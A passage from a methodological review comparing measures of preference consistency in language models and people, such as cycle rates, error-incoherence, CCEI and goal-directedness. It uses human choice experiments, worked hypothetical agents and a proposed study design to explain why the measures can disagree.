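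The 20 models are also not independent observations, because eleven came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and models from one company are likely to share training data and methods. The two lowest scores belonged to Llama models, so a peculiarity of that family could affect the trend. Wang and colleagues checked another of their findings, that more capable models are more averse to tedious tasks, by leaving out one family at a time. The correlation fell to 0.49 without the Gemini models. The same check would be useful for cycle rates. Comparing models of different sizes within one family, as Hägele and colleagues did, removes many differences in training, but the result may apply only to that family.

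Temperature can change a model's cycle rate without changing its preferences. Suppose a model answers with a single token and picks its preferred option 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the model picks that option 94% of the time. Under the formula p(1 − p), its cycle rate falls from 16% to about 6%. Using the same temperature for every model, as Wang and colleagues did, removes an obvious difference but doesn't make the models equally random, because training may leave one model's probabilities more concentrated than another's. Researchers should test more than one temperature, including the one people normally use.

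The capability score should also come from the reasoning setting used in the experiment. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could adjust how much they reasoned about each choice, but Wang and colleagues used index scores measured with reasoning on. If the models reasoned little about most choices, those scores overstate the capability they used in the experiment.

### Adjusting for what a model is able to do

Another approach is to measure ability separately and adjust for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

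GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of random actions, and R_able is the result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The score is 1 if the model fully used its abilities and 0 if it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. To estimate R_able, the researchers first gave the model a simpler task, estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose two models get these results:

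| Model | Random tower | Tower at full ability | Actual tower | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.0 cm | 17.2 cm | 16.1 cm | 0.5 |
| B | 15.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.0 |

Model A builds a slightly taller tower but uses only half of its advantage over chance. Model B is worse at measuring but does as well as it can.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025 on this task and three others that involved planning or building two towers of similar height. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the longer context didn't explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only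 one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The models' order stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at one task.

The score depends on how well the simpler tasks measure a model's abilities. If a model is careless on those tasks too, R_able will be too low and its goal-directedness will look too high. The model also has to understand how the simpler tasks fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. The researchers read the logs to check this, added a hint to three of the tasks, and dropped models that failed to understand a task. A low score may also mean that the model is pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

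*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem, because an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. The researchers first gave the agent ordinary capability tests, then changed its environment and added further goals.

### A worked comparison of two models

Suppose researchers want to know whether a large model ranks holidays more consistently than a small one from the same family. They describe 40 trips, each with a fare, a hotel price and a number of nights. These make 780 pairs. For each pair, they ask each model which trip it prefers and, in separate conversations, which costs less in total. They ask each question 20 times, ten times with each trip listed first, and run the experiment with reasoning on and off.

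The researchers analyze the cost questions first and keep only the trips that both models can compare on cost with at least 95% accuracy, so that both models face the same trips and understand them. They also report results for all 40 trips.

Next they need to allow for difficulty, which here means how close the trips are in value to each model. They fit one noisy ranking to each model's choices and simulate a chooser that follows it, with the same number of answers per pair. The results might look like this:

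| Cycle rate | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 14% | 6% |
| Majority of 20 answers | 2% | 5% |
| Majority of 20 answers, simulated chooser | 2% | 1% |

In this invented example, the small model has one ranking that it follows unreliably, while the large model reliably gives answers that don't fit any ranking. When the researchers take the majority answer, most of the small model's cycles disappear, and the rest are no more common than one noisy ranking would produce. Most of the large model's cycles remain. The large model still looks more than twice as consistent when judged on single answers alone, and someone choosing a model to answer one question at a time might still prefer it.

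Before accepting this result, the researchers would check that it holds at another temperature, with the trips reworded, and when the model is told it is being benchmarked. They would also need more model families before drawing any conclusion about capability. If size made no difference, the larger model would still have the lower excess of cycles in all three families one time in eight. With eight families, the larger model would have the lower excess in every family by chance one time in 256.

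## How inconsistent are people on the same tests?

People also make circular choices and change their minds, so a cycle rate alone doesn't show whether a model is unusually inconsistent. Psychologists and economists have measured these inconsistencies in people for decades, mostly by offering them gambles with real payoffs. The results vary so much with the gambles and the people that there is no single human rate to compare a model with.

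### Cycles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce preference cycles. The experiment used five gambles whose payoffs fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each card gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance only as part of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the higher payoff between neighboring gambles but the better chance between gambles far apart, which would produce a cycle.

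After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, Tversky kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. One student took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighboring gambles, yet preferred the lowest-paying gamble to the highest-paying one 85% of the time. The majority choices of six students formed cycles, and five of the six were statistically significant by Tversky's test. When Tversky explained transitivity, the students were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

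Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to produce cycles, so we can't infer from the experiment how common cycles are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober also dispute that the experiment found intransitive preferences, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Majority choices can form a cycle even if every choice came from a transitive ranking, so they tested whether a mixture of such rankings could have produced each student's choices. Only one of the eight students clearly failed this test.

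Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, and added two new sets of gambles. They counted cycles among single answers, taking each student's first answers to all the pairs together, then the second answers, and so on. Their counts give these rates:

| Gambles | Average cycle rate | Range across students | Students who clearly failed the mixture test |
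|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, adjusted for inflation | 10.9% | 0–24% | 1 of 18 |
| Cash, all with the same expected value | 11.5% | 0–27.5% | 1 of 18 |
| Gift certificates | 2.7% | 0–12% | 0 of 18 |

The same student failed both cash tests. That student's cycle rate on Tversky's gambles was 14.5%, lower than the rates of several students who passed. The student with a rate of 27.5%, higher than coin flips would produce, also passed. This was possible because a mixture of rankings can produce cycles in up to a third of triples.

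Other attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern also failed, according to *Risky decision making*. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reviewed Tversky's data and four replications, and report that Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against the mixture model for about a quarter of the participants. The Bayesian method and the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used can disagree about the same person. For one student in Tversky's study, the test gave a p-value of 0.34, so a mixture could easily have produced the choices, but the Bayesian comparison favored an unrestricted model over the mixture by ten to one.

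Regenwetter and colleagues are right that varying preferences can explain many apparent cycles, but passing their test is only weak evidence that a person's preferences are transitive. A quarter is probably too high an estimate for people in general, because two of the five studies selected participants who seemed likely to choose in cycles, and all five used gambles designed to produce cycles.

### Reversals

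People often choose differently when they face the same decision again, as Hey and Orme (1994) and earlier studies found. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between the same 47 pairs of gambles four times. Two answers from the same person to the same question differed 19.3% of the time. Hey (2001) found a rate of 10.2% with a larger version of the same set, but that rate is only for consecutive rounds. People in the 2024 experiment were less consistent when the repetitions were further apart, which may explain part of the difference.

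If someone follows one ranking with probability p in every answer, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the probability of a cycle. A reversal rate of 19.3% therefore implies a cycle rate of about 10%, close to the 10.9% for Tversky's gambles. The two rates come from different people and gambles, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that ordinary wavering could account for most of the cycles.

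Spicer and colleagues also found that, with practice, people became more consistent and increasingly followed simple rules, but they did not become more likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value. Repeating the questions in the same order made no difference.

Some reversals may not be inconsistent, because someone who is indifferent between two gambles can reasonably take either. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) allowed for this in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, and let them put off a choice at a small expected cost. In the last round, the choices of 57.5% fitted a strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first round. About a quarter were consistent through all 75 decisions, and about half of those were indifferent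 between at least two lotteries. People seldom put off a choice, and when they did, the decision was usually hard.

### Budget choices

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) reports the largest of these experiments on budget choices. The researchers recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online, dividing a budget between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. The average CCEI, which is 1 for perfect consistency, was 0.881.

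People with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes. The gap between older and younger people was 5.1 points. Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those with a CCEI one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth on average. The relationship hardly changed when the researchers allowed for other possible explanations, such as past income. This is good evidence that the score reflects something that matters outside the experiment, though it doesn't prove that consistent choices make people richer.

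The CCEI does not detect a habit of putting everything into the first account, so Choi and colleagues also checked for that. They combined each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping them should not matter to a sensible investor. The average CCEI for the combined choices fell to 0.733. The same check would detect position bias in a language model.

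The average also depends on whom researchers test and how. These are results from four groups that made similar choices between two risky accounts:

| Participants | Decisions | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults, online | 25 | 0.881 |
| Supermarket customers in China | 22 | 0.941 |
| Students and staff at Berkeley, in a laboratory | 50 | 0.954 |
| People in the US, tested alongside GPT-3.5 | 25 | 0.980 |

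Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953 when it made its 25 risk decisions one at a time. It was more consistent than the average Dutch adult, about as consistent as the Berkeley group, and less consistent than the Americans.

Researchers have applied the same tests to actual shopping. In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money pump index in a study of households' supermarket purchases. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CCEI of 0.976 for those households. This looks better than most laboratory results, but Echenique, Lee and Shum combined each household's purchases into monthly totals for broad groups of products.

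Without that grouping, shoppers look far less consistent. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) analyzed the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households by barcode and estimated that poor decisions wasted almost half of their everyday budgets. They argue that grouping requires strong assumptions about people's preferences. But in daily data, a household that buys rice on Monday and pasta on Tuesday may look inconsistent only because it still has rice in the cupboard. Crawford and Pless reply that an artifact would not be related to people's feelings, and they found that people who reported stress or worry made more consistent purchases. That shows the measure contains some information about the shopper, but much of the estimated waste could still come from the method of analysis.

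### Are consistent people consistent everywhere?

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who are more consistent in experiments are also more consistent when they shop. The 1,055 Chinese customers in the table above had also bought meat and vegetables every month for two years. Their average CCEI was 0.946 for these purchases, almost the same as the 0.941 in the experiment. Yet the two scores were uncorrelated, and three other indices gave the same result.

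Despite the similar averages, a CCEI of about 0.94 was much weaker evidence of consistency in the supermarket than in the experiment. When the researchers compared each person's choices with random rearrangements of them, 77% of people looked like approximate utility maximizers in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket.

The missing correlation may be partly due to unreliable supermarket scores. Customers' scores for one two-year period correlated only 0.11 to 0.19 with their scores for another. Suppose the supermarket score has a reliability (its correlation with a repeat of the same measurement) of 0.15, and the experimental score has one of 0.4. If the underlying abilities were identical, the expected correlation between the scores would be √(0.15 × 0.4), or about 0.24, which would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,055. But if the true correlation between the abilities were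 0.2, the expected correlation between the scores would be about 0.05, which could go unnoticed. The study is therefore good evidence against one general ability that determines consistency everywhere, but much weaker evidence that consistency in the two settings is unrelated.

Scores were more closely related within the laboratory. Another 302 people divided budgets between risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Some of this correlation may come from habits people carried from one task to the next. For example, people who chose near the middle of the menu in the risk task were more than twice as likely as others to do so when sharing money.

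### Comparing people with models

In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had a cycle rate of about 2.5%. Students had a rate of 11% when choosing between cash gambles, but the same students had a rate of only 2.7% when choosing between gift certificates. GPT-4o's options varied widely, which may have made many of its choices easy too. We can therefore learn very little from these figures about whether GPT-4o is more consistent than people.

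Unlike a model in a new conversation, a person may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. This is a problem for the mixture test too, because it assumes that people draw at random from their preferences each time they choose (Birnbaum, 2011, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*). Both Tversky and Regenwetter's group inserted other gambles between repetitions to make earlier choices harder to remember.

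People may also get tired, although practice had a larger effect in several of these experiments. The customers whom Chen and colleagues tested had an average CCEI of 0.967 in the first half of the experiment and 0.981 in the second. Both averages are higher than the overall 0.941 because each half has fewer decisions and so fewer chances for a violation. A model that answers every question in a new conversation gets neither tired nor practiced. A model that answers them all in one conversation is more like a person in this respect, but it can reread its exact earlier answers.

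Pooling many people's choices creates a different problem, because the pooled data can look inconsistent even when each person is consistent. Suppose 90 people out of 100 always prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and the other ten always prefer Bangkok. The pooled choices are 90% for Cardiff, though nobody ever changes their answer. A single model that picks Cardiff 90% of the time, if asked twice, will give two different answers 18% of the time. Its answers should be compared with repeated answers from one person, and its score with the spread of scores across individuals.

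The comparison also depends on how precise the data are. Most of the sets of moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected from models could not have come from any mixture of transitive rankings, whereas nearly all the students passed the mixture test. But Wasson and colleagues read the models' choice probabilities directly, so even a tiny departure from such a mixture counted. With only 20 answers per pair, a person's departure has to be fairly large to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing the two fairly would require drawing 20 answers per pair from the model and applying the same statistical test.

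A sound comparison would give people and models the same options in the same format, ask each question equally often, and analyze each person separately. The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 came fairly close. It found that changing the format lowered the model's scores more than people's. This finding is more informative than the difference between their original scores, but GPT-3.5 is too old for us to learn much from it about current models.

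Regenwetter and colleagues published results for each student, so their gambles would be a good starting point for an experiment with newer models. Researchers would also need to test people and models on new amounts and odds, since a model may have learned about Tversky's gambles from the many papers that discuss them.

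## Why can the measures give opposite verdicts on the same model?

A language model can do well on one measure of coherence and badly on another, because each measure detects some kinds of disorder and misses others. Similarly, one student in the 2011 repeat of Tversky's experiment had more cycles than coin tosses would produce, yet passed the mixture test.

### Five simple agents

Suppose five agents choose between trips for a user who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. An agent makes an error when it picks the trip the user ranks lower.

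- The gapped agent prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but has a preferential gap between Bangkok and each of the other two. If it has to choose anyway, it tosses a coin.
- The circular agent always picks Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff.
- The first-listed agent picks whichever trip comes first in the question.
- The noisy agent has the same ranking as the user and follows it in 90% of its answers.
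- The changeable agent has the same ranking as the user in the morning and reverses it at noon.

A researcher asks about every pair many times, lists the two trips in random order, and spreads the questions evenly over the day. The agents also divide a budget between coffee and tea, and the researcher calculates a CCEI for each agent from these choices. The circular agent buys more of whichever drink costs more, and the first-listed agent spends everything on coffee because it always comes first on the menu.

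| Measure | Gapped | Circular | First-listed | Noisy | Changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate, single answers | 25% | 100% | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Completeness | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes at any moment |
| Invariance to listing order | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| CCEI | Up to 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
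| Goal stability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Who can exploit it | A trader whose swaps it accepts without preferring them | A trader who charges for each swap | Anyone who orders the options | A trader who can repeat offers | A trader who waits until noon |

The circular agent has the worst possible cycle rate but the best possible error-incoherence. It always gets two of the pairs right and always gets Cardiff and Amsterdam wrong, so none of its error comes from variance. The noisy agent has the lowest cycle rate of the five agents but the highest error-incoherence, because its errors are random slips.

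The other three agents get identical scores on both measures, for unrelated reasons. The gapped agent has no cycle in its preferences, but forcing it to choose creates a cycle in its choices whenever the coin lands on Bangkok over Cardiff and Amsterdam over Bangkok. If it could decline to choose, its cycle rate would be zero. The changeable agent's cycles disappear if the researcher asks all the questions before noon. The first-listed agent reverses every answer when the researcher swaps the order of the two trips. It also fails the completeness test, because adding a free breakfast to one of the trips doesn't change its choice.

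A careless protocol can make the first-listed agent look perfectly coherent. If the researcher always lists the trips alphabetically, the agent picks Amsterdam over both of the others and Bangkok over Cardiff. These choices form a consistent ranking that is the exact reverse of the user's, so the agent's cycle rate and error-incoherence are both zero.

Adding up the changeable agent's answers over a day is like holding an election among its earlier and later selves. Voters with consistent rankings can together produce an inconsistent result, an idea that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* traces to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections.

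The agents also lose money under different assumptions. The circular agent loses to the simple money pump if it pays for each swap it prefers and has neither foresight nor memory. The gapped agent loses only if it accepts swaps it has no preference about and ignores what it has already given up.

The noisy agent loses to a trader who repeats an offer until the agent accepts it by mistake, unless the agent keeps a record of past offers. The changeable agent will pay for a ticket to Cardiff in the morning and one to Amsterdam in the afternoon, unless it foresees the change and refuses to buy a ticket it will soon want to give up. The agent that always picks the first-listed option will give its ticket to anyone who lists "accept" before "refuse". It is unclear whether that counts as a loss, since nothing in the agent's choices suggests that it values tickets or money.

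### Where one measure constrains another

Some of the measures are logically linked. If an agent applies one fixed utility function to the trips without error, its preferences are complete and transitive, and listing order doesn't affect its choices except when there are ties. If it applies an increasing utility function to budgets, it also satisfies GARP. But an agent that reversed the user's ranking would pass all these tests and get every question wrong.

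Greater decisiveness lowers the cycle rate if an agent has a single ranking and makes independent mistakes. Its choices among three options then form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a mistake in each comparison. Without a single ranking, greater decisiveness may not lower the cycle rate. An agent that always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A is perfectly decisive, but its choices always form a cycle.

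Even a partial position bias produces cycles. Suppose a model has a consistent ranking but takes the first option in 40% of its answers, whichever option it prefers. In half of those answers the first option is the one it prefers, so its answers match its ranking 80% of the time. Its cycle rate is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%.

Accuracy also limits the cycle rate on factual questions. If Cardiff is cheaper than Bangkok and Bangkok is cheaper than Amsterdam, Cardiff must be cheaper than Amsterdam, so any cycle contains at least one wrong answer. A model that gets 99% of such comparisons right can therefore have cycles in at most 3% of triples. Its error-incoherence can range from 0, if it always gets the same 1% of questions wrong, to 0.99, if it is equally likely to get any question wrong. So a very capable model will have a low cycle rate on easy factual comparisons, whatever its error-incoherence.

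### One set of answers, two verdicts

A larger model can do better than a smaller one on one measure and worse on the other, even when both measures are computed from the same answers. Suppose two models answer questions about which of two trips costs less in total. These questions have correct answers, and the answers should form a ranking, so both measures apply. For every pair of trips, the small model is right 70% of the time and the large one 95%, and their mistakes are independent.

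| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | 21% | 4.75% |
| Squared bias | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0.0475 |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Here the cycle rate and the variance both equal p(1 − p). The cycle rate measures how common random slips are, while error-incoherence measures the share of total error those same slips account for. The cycle rate fell by 77% along with the variance, but total error fell by 83%, so error-incoherence rose.

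The exact match between cycle rate and variance depends on every pair being equally hard. Error-incoherence also doesn't have to rise as a model improves. Suppose the large model never slips but has one false belief, that Amsterdam is slightly cheaper than Bangkok. If the two trips are next to each other in the ranking, its answers still form a consistent order, and it always makes the same mistake. Its cycle rate and error-incoherence are both zero, so it does better than the small model on both measures.

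### Answer keys, averaging and long tasks

Changing the answer key can change a model's error-incoherence even if its behavior stays the same. The noisy agent picks Cardiff over Bangkok 90% of the time. If the user had the opposite ranking, the agent would be wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, and its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. Its cycle rate would still be 9%. Preference experiments avoid this problem because they have no answer key. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between states of the world, neither choice counted as an error.

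Researchers who study preferences also often average repeated answers, which reduces the variance that error-incoherence measures. If they ask the noisy agent each question 20 times, its majority answers contain almost no cycles, and the error-incoherence of its averaged answers is 0.31 instead of 0.9. Researchers who average answers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model from those who don't.

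Which version is more useful depends on the purpose. *Multiple latent orderings* points out that a user receives only one sampled response, so a model's average preference can look stable while people who ask it the same question get different advice. Averaging helps someone who wants to know what a model tends to favor because it removes the variation between responses, but that variation matters to someone deciding whether to trust a single recommendation.

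Task length can also make the measures disagree. A model that follows its ranking 99% of the time has a cycle rate of about 1%. But an agent that makes 100 such choices in a row departs from its ranking at least once in 63% of its runs. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance typically builds up over a run unless something corrects it.

A simple calculation shows how much correction matters. Suppose that each step adds an independent random error with variance s². Without correction, the variance after 100 steps is 100s². If the agent also halves its existing error at every step, the variance never exceeds

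s² / (1 − ¼) = 1.33s².

The two agents are equally reliable at any one step, but after 100 steps the variance of the first is 75 times that of the second. A test of separate questions with one-letter answers would not distinguish them.

A comparison between two models can also depend on how long they work. On the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues found that o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence but had the steepest rise as the number of actions increased. Error-incoherence in o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. A benchmark of short repairs would therefore favor o3-mini more than a benchmark of long ones.

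A weak agent may look more consistent than a strong one because it gets stuck. In the experiment where small transformers imitated an optimizer, the smaller models eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance. Their error-incoherence leveled off below that of the larger models, which kept moving toward the target.

### Different models and different tasks

The two best-known results, from Mazeika and colleagues and Hägele and colleagues, do not show opposite trends in the same models. Mazeika and colleagues tested one-letter choices and used MMLU scores to measure capability. Hägele and colleagues mostly tested models that reason before answering. They used MMLU as one of the tests and parameter count as an imperfect proxy for capability. Both groups tested some of Meta's Llama 3 models, but Llama 3 is the family in which error-incoherence did not rise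 on the hardest MMLU questions.

Even with a single measure, changing the task can change the result. *Multiple latent orderings* estimated how many separate rankings it takes to explain each model's choices:

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Whom to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

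Someone who tested OLMo only on half-lives would conclude that it has one stable ranking, while someone who tested it only on city populations would conclude that it has about five. Some of these estimates are uncertain, because the fitting method worked less well on simulated data with five rankings and OLMo's result for jokes came from a fit that did not converge properly. But the differences between tasks are too large to ignore when comparing experiments that use different tasks and models.

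### Several measures on the same models

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) came closest to a joint study by testing seven recent models for consistency, stability under rewording, and accuracy. In one problem, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the source's record. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that one of the sources is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless.

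The answers should obey the law of total probability. With the correct values for this problem,

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

where 0.258 is the probability that the source is careful and 0.114 is the probability of closure if it is. Suppose a model gives the four numbers on the left but answers 40% when asked directly whether the plant will close. Potash measured the gap between 40% and 30.7% in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which makes it 0.41.

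Such a gap could be a chance result of the wording, so Potash asked some questions in three ways. Let r̄ be the average gap for one question over the three wordings, and σ² the typical variance between wordings. The persistent part of the gap is then

√(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

where subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging three gaps. In the table, the final column is the squared noise divided by the sum of the squared noise and the squared persistent part, a calculation modeled on error-incoherence.

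| Model | Average gap | Noise | Persistent part | Error against the truth | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 56% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 76% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 96% |
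| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 77% |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap and almost the same noise, but Gemini's persistent part is more than twice as large. Averaging several answers to the same question should therefore remove more of GLM's inconsistency than of Gemini's. DeepSeek and Claude Opus are about equally accurate and equally noisy, but only DeepSeek has a detectable persistent part.

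Ranking the seven models by noise share is misleading. Claude Opus would rank as the least coherent and Claude Haiku as among the most coherent, even though Haiku has more noise and more persistent inconsistency. Opus has a high noise share because it has almost no persistent inconsistency, just as the large model in the travel-cost example has high error-incoherence because it has almost no bias.

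The estimates of the persistent part are imprecise because they rest on only 83 comparisons. GLM's 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.25 and Gemini's from 0.10 to 0.40, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Potash also asked each wording only once, so the measured rewording noise includes ordinary variation between runs.

The probabilities that each of these models gave to the possible states, such as careful and careless, nearly always added up to 1, so a simpler test that checked only those sums would have found almost nothing wrong. The inconsistencies appeared when a model had to combine these probabilities with other judgments, especially if the problem described the evidence in words instead of numbers.

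Within each model, answers with larger gaps were less accurate (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one is wrong. The gap could still be useful, since anyone can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

Potash compared a model's answers to different wordings of the same question and found that longer reasoning had no detectable effect on the gap between them. Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence in longer answers to the same question. These results are compatible because Potash measured differences between wordings, while error-incoherence is measured across repeated runs of the same question.

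Other studies also show models changing places when the measure changes. *Incoherent Values?* compared ladders of improving outcomes with fixed alternatives, and scored the resulting curves in two ways. These are the results for three GPT-5.4 models with reasoning off:

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 82.3% |
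| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 77.2% |

Nano ranks worst of the three models on the first score, which a single dip can ruin, but best on the second, which a model fails if its curve is flat. Nano probably responds to the improvements more often than the larger models do, but less steadily.

For GPT-5, more reasoning appears to reduce consistency, increase it or make no difference, depending on the prompt. In the diagnosis tasks set by Yamin and colleagues, the fitted costs explained more of the model's decisions at minimal reasoning than at high reasoning with the original prompt. When the prompt included the correct probability of illness, they explained 89.8% at minimal reasoning and 99.2% at high reasoning. When the prompt specified the costs to use, the figures were 77.4% and 77.3%.

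Measures that seem closely related may also give different results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a strong relationship between reflexivity, which detects position bias, and the effect of adding an irrelevant third option. But across its twelve models, the two scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.4. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had the second-best score on reflexivity (0.797) but the fourth-worst on irrelevant alternatives (0.327).

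Position bias and cycles tend to go together, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. *EigenBench* (2025) measured both in five older models that judged pairs of responses. Almost every measure of bias fell when the judge reflected on the responses in a separate step before comparing them.

### What a joint study would measure

None of these studies measured both cycle rate and error-incoherence, but the data for a first attempt may already exist. In *Multiple latent orderings*, seven models repeatedly compared cities by population and isotopes by half-life. These comparisons have correct answers, so someone could calculate both measures from the same replies and check whether the two measures rank the models differently. The results would be weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from different families and generations.

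A new study should test several sizes of model from each of several families on three kinds of tasks involving the same set of trips. The first would ask which of two trips costs less. Because this has a correct answer, researchers could calculate the squared bias, the variance and the cycle rate from the replies. The second would ask which trip the model prefers. There is no correct answer here, but researchers could still measure cycles and the effects of order and wording, and could slightly improve one option to look for preferential gaps. The third would ask the model to book trips for a user with a stated ranking, over hundreds of steps and with some messages that argue for a different ranking. Researchers could then measure goal drift by comparing early and late bookings.

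The researchers should report bias, variance and their ratio, and calculate every score both from single answers and from averages of the same number of answers. They should also let the models trade tasks as described earlier.

Different explanations predict different results. If larger models have the same rankings as small ones but follow them more reliably, cycles should become rarer in single answers but change little in majority answers. Variance should also fall, and error-incoherence should rise wherever bias falls faster than variance. If larger models have more consistent rankings, cycles should become rarer in majority answers too. If the improvement is a decline in position bias, it should mostly disappear when researchers average over both orders of the options. And if larger models rank trips more consistently in short questions but stray further from the user's ranking by the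 end of a long task, greater capability has improved one kind of coherence and worsened another in the same models.
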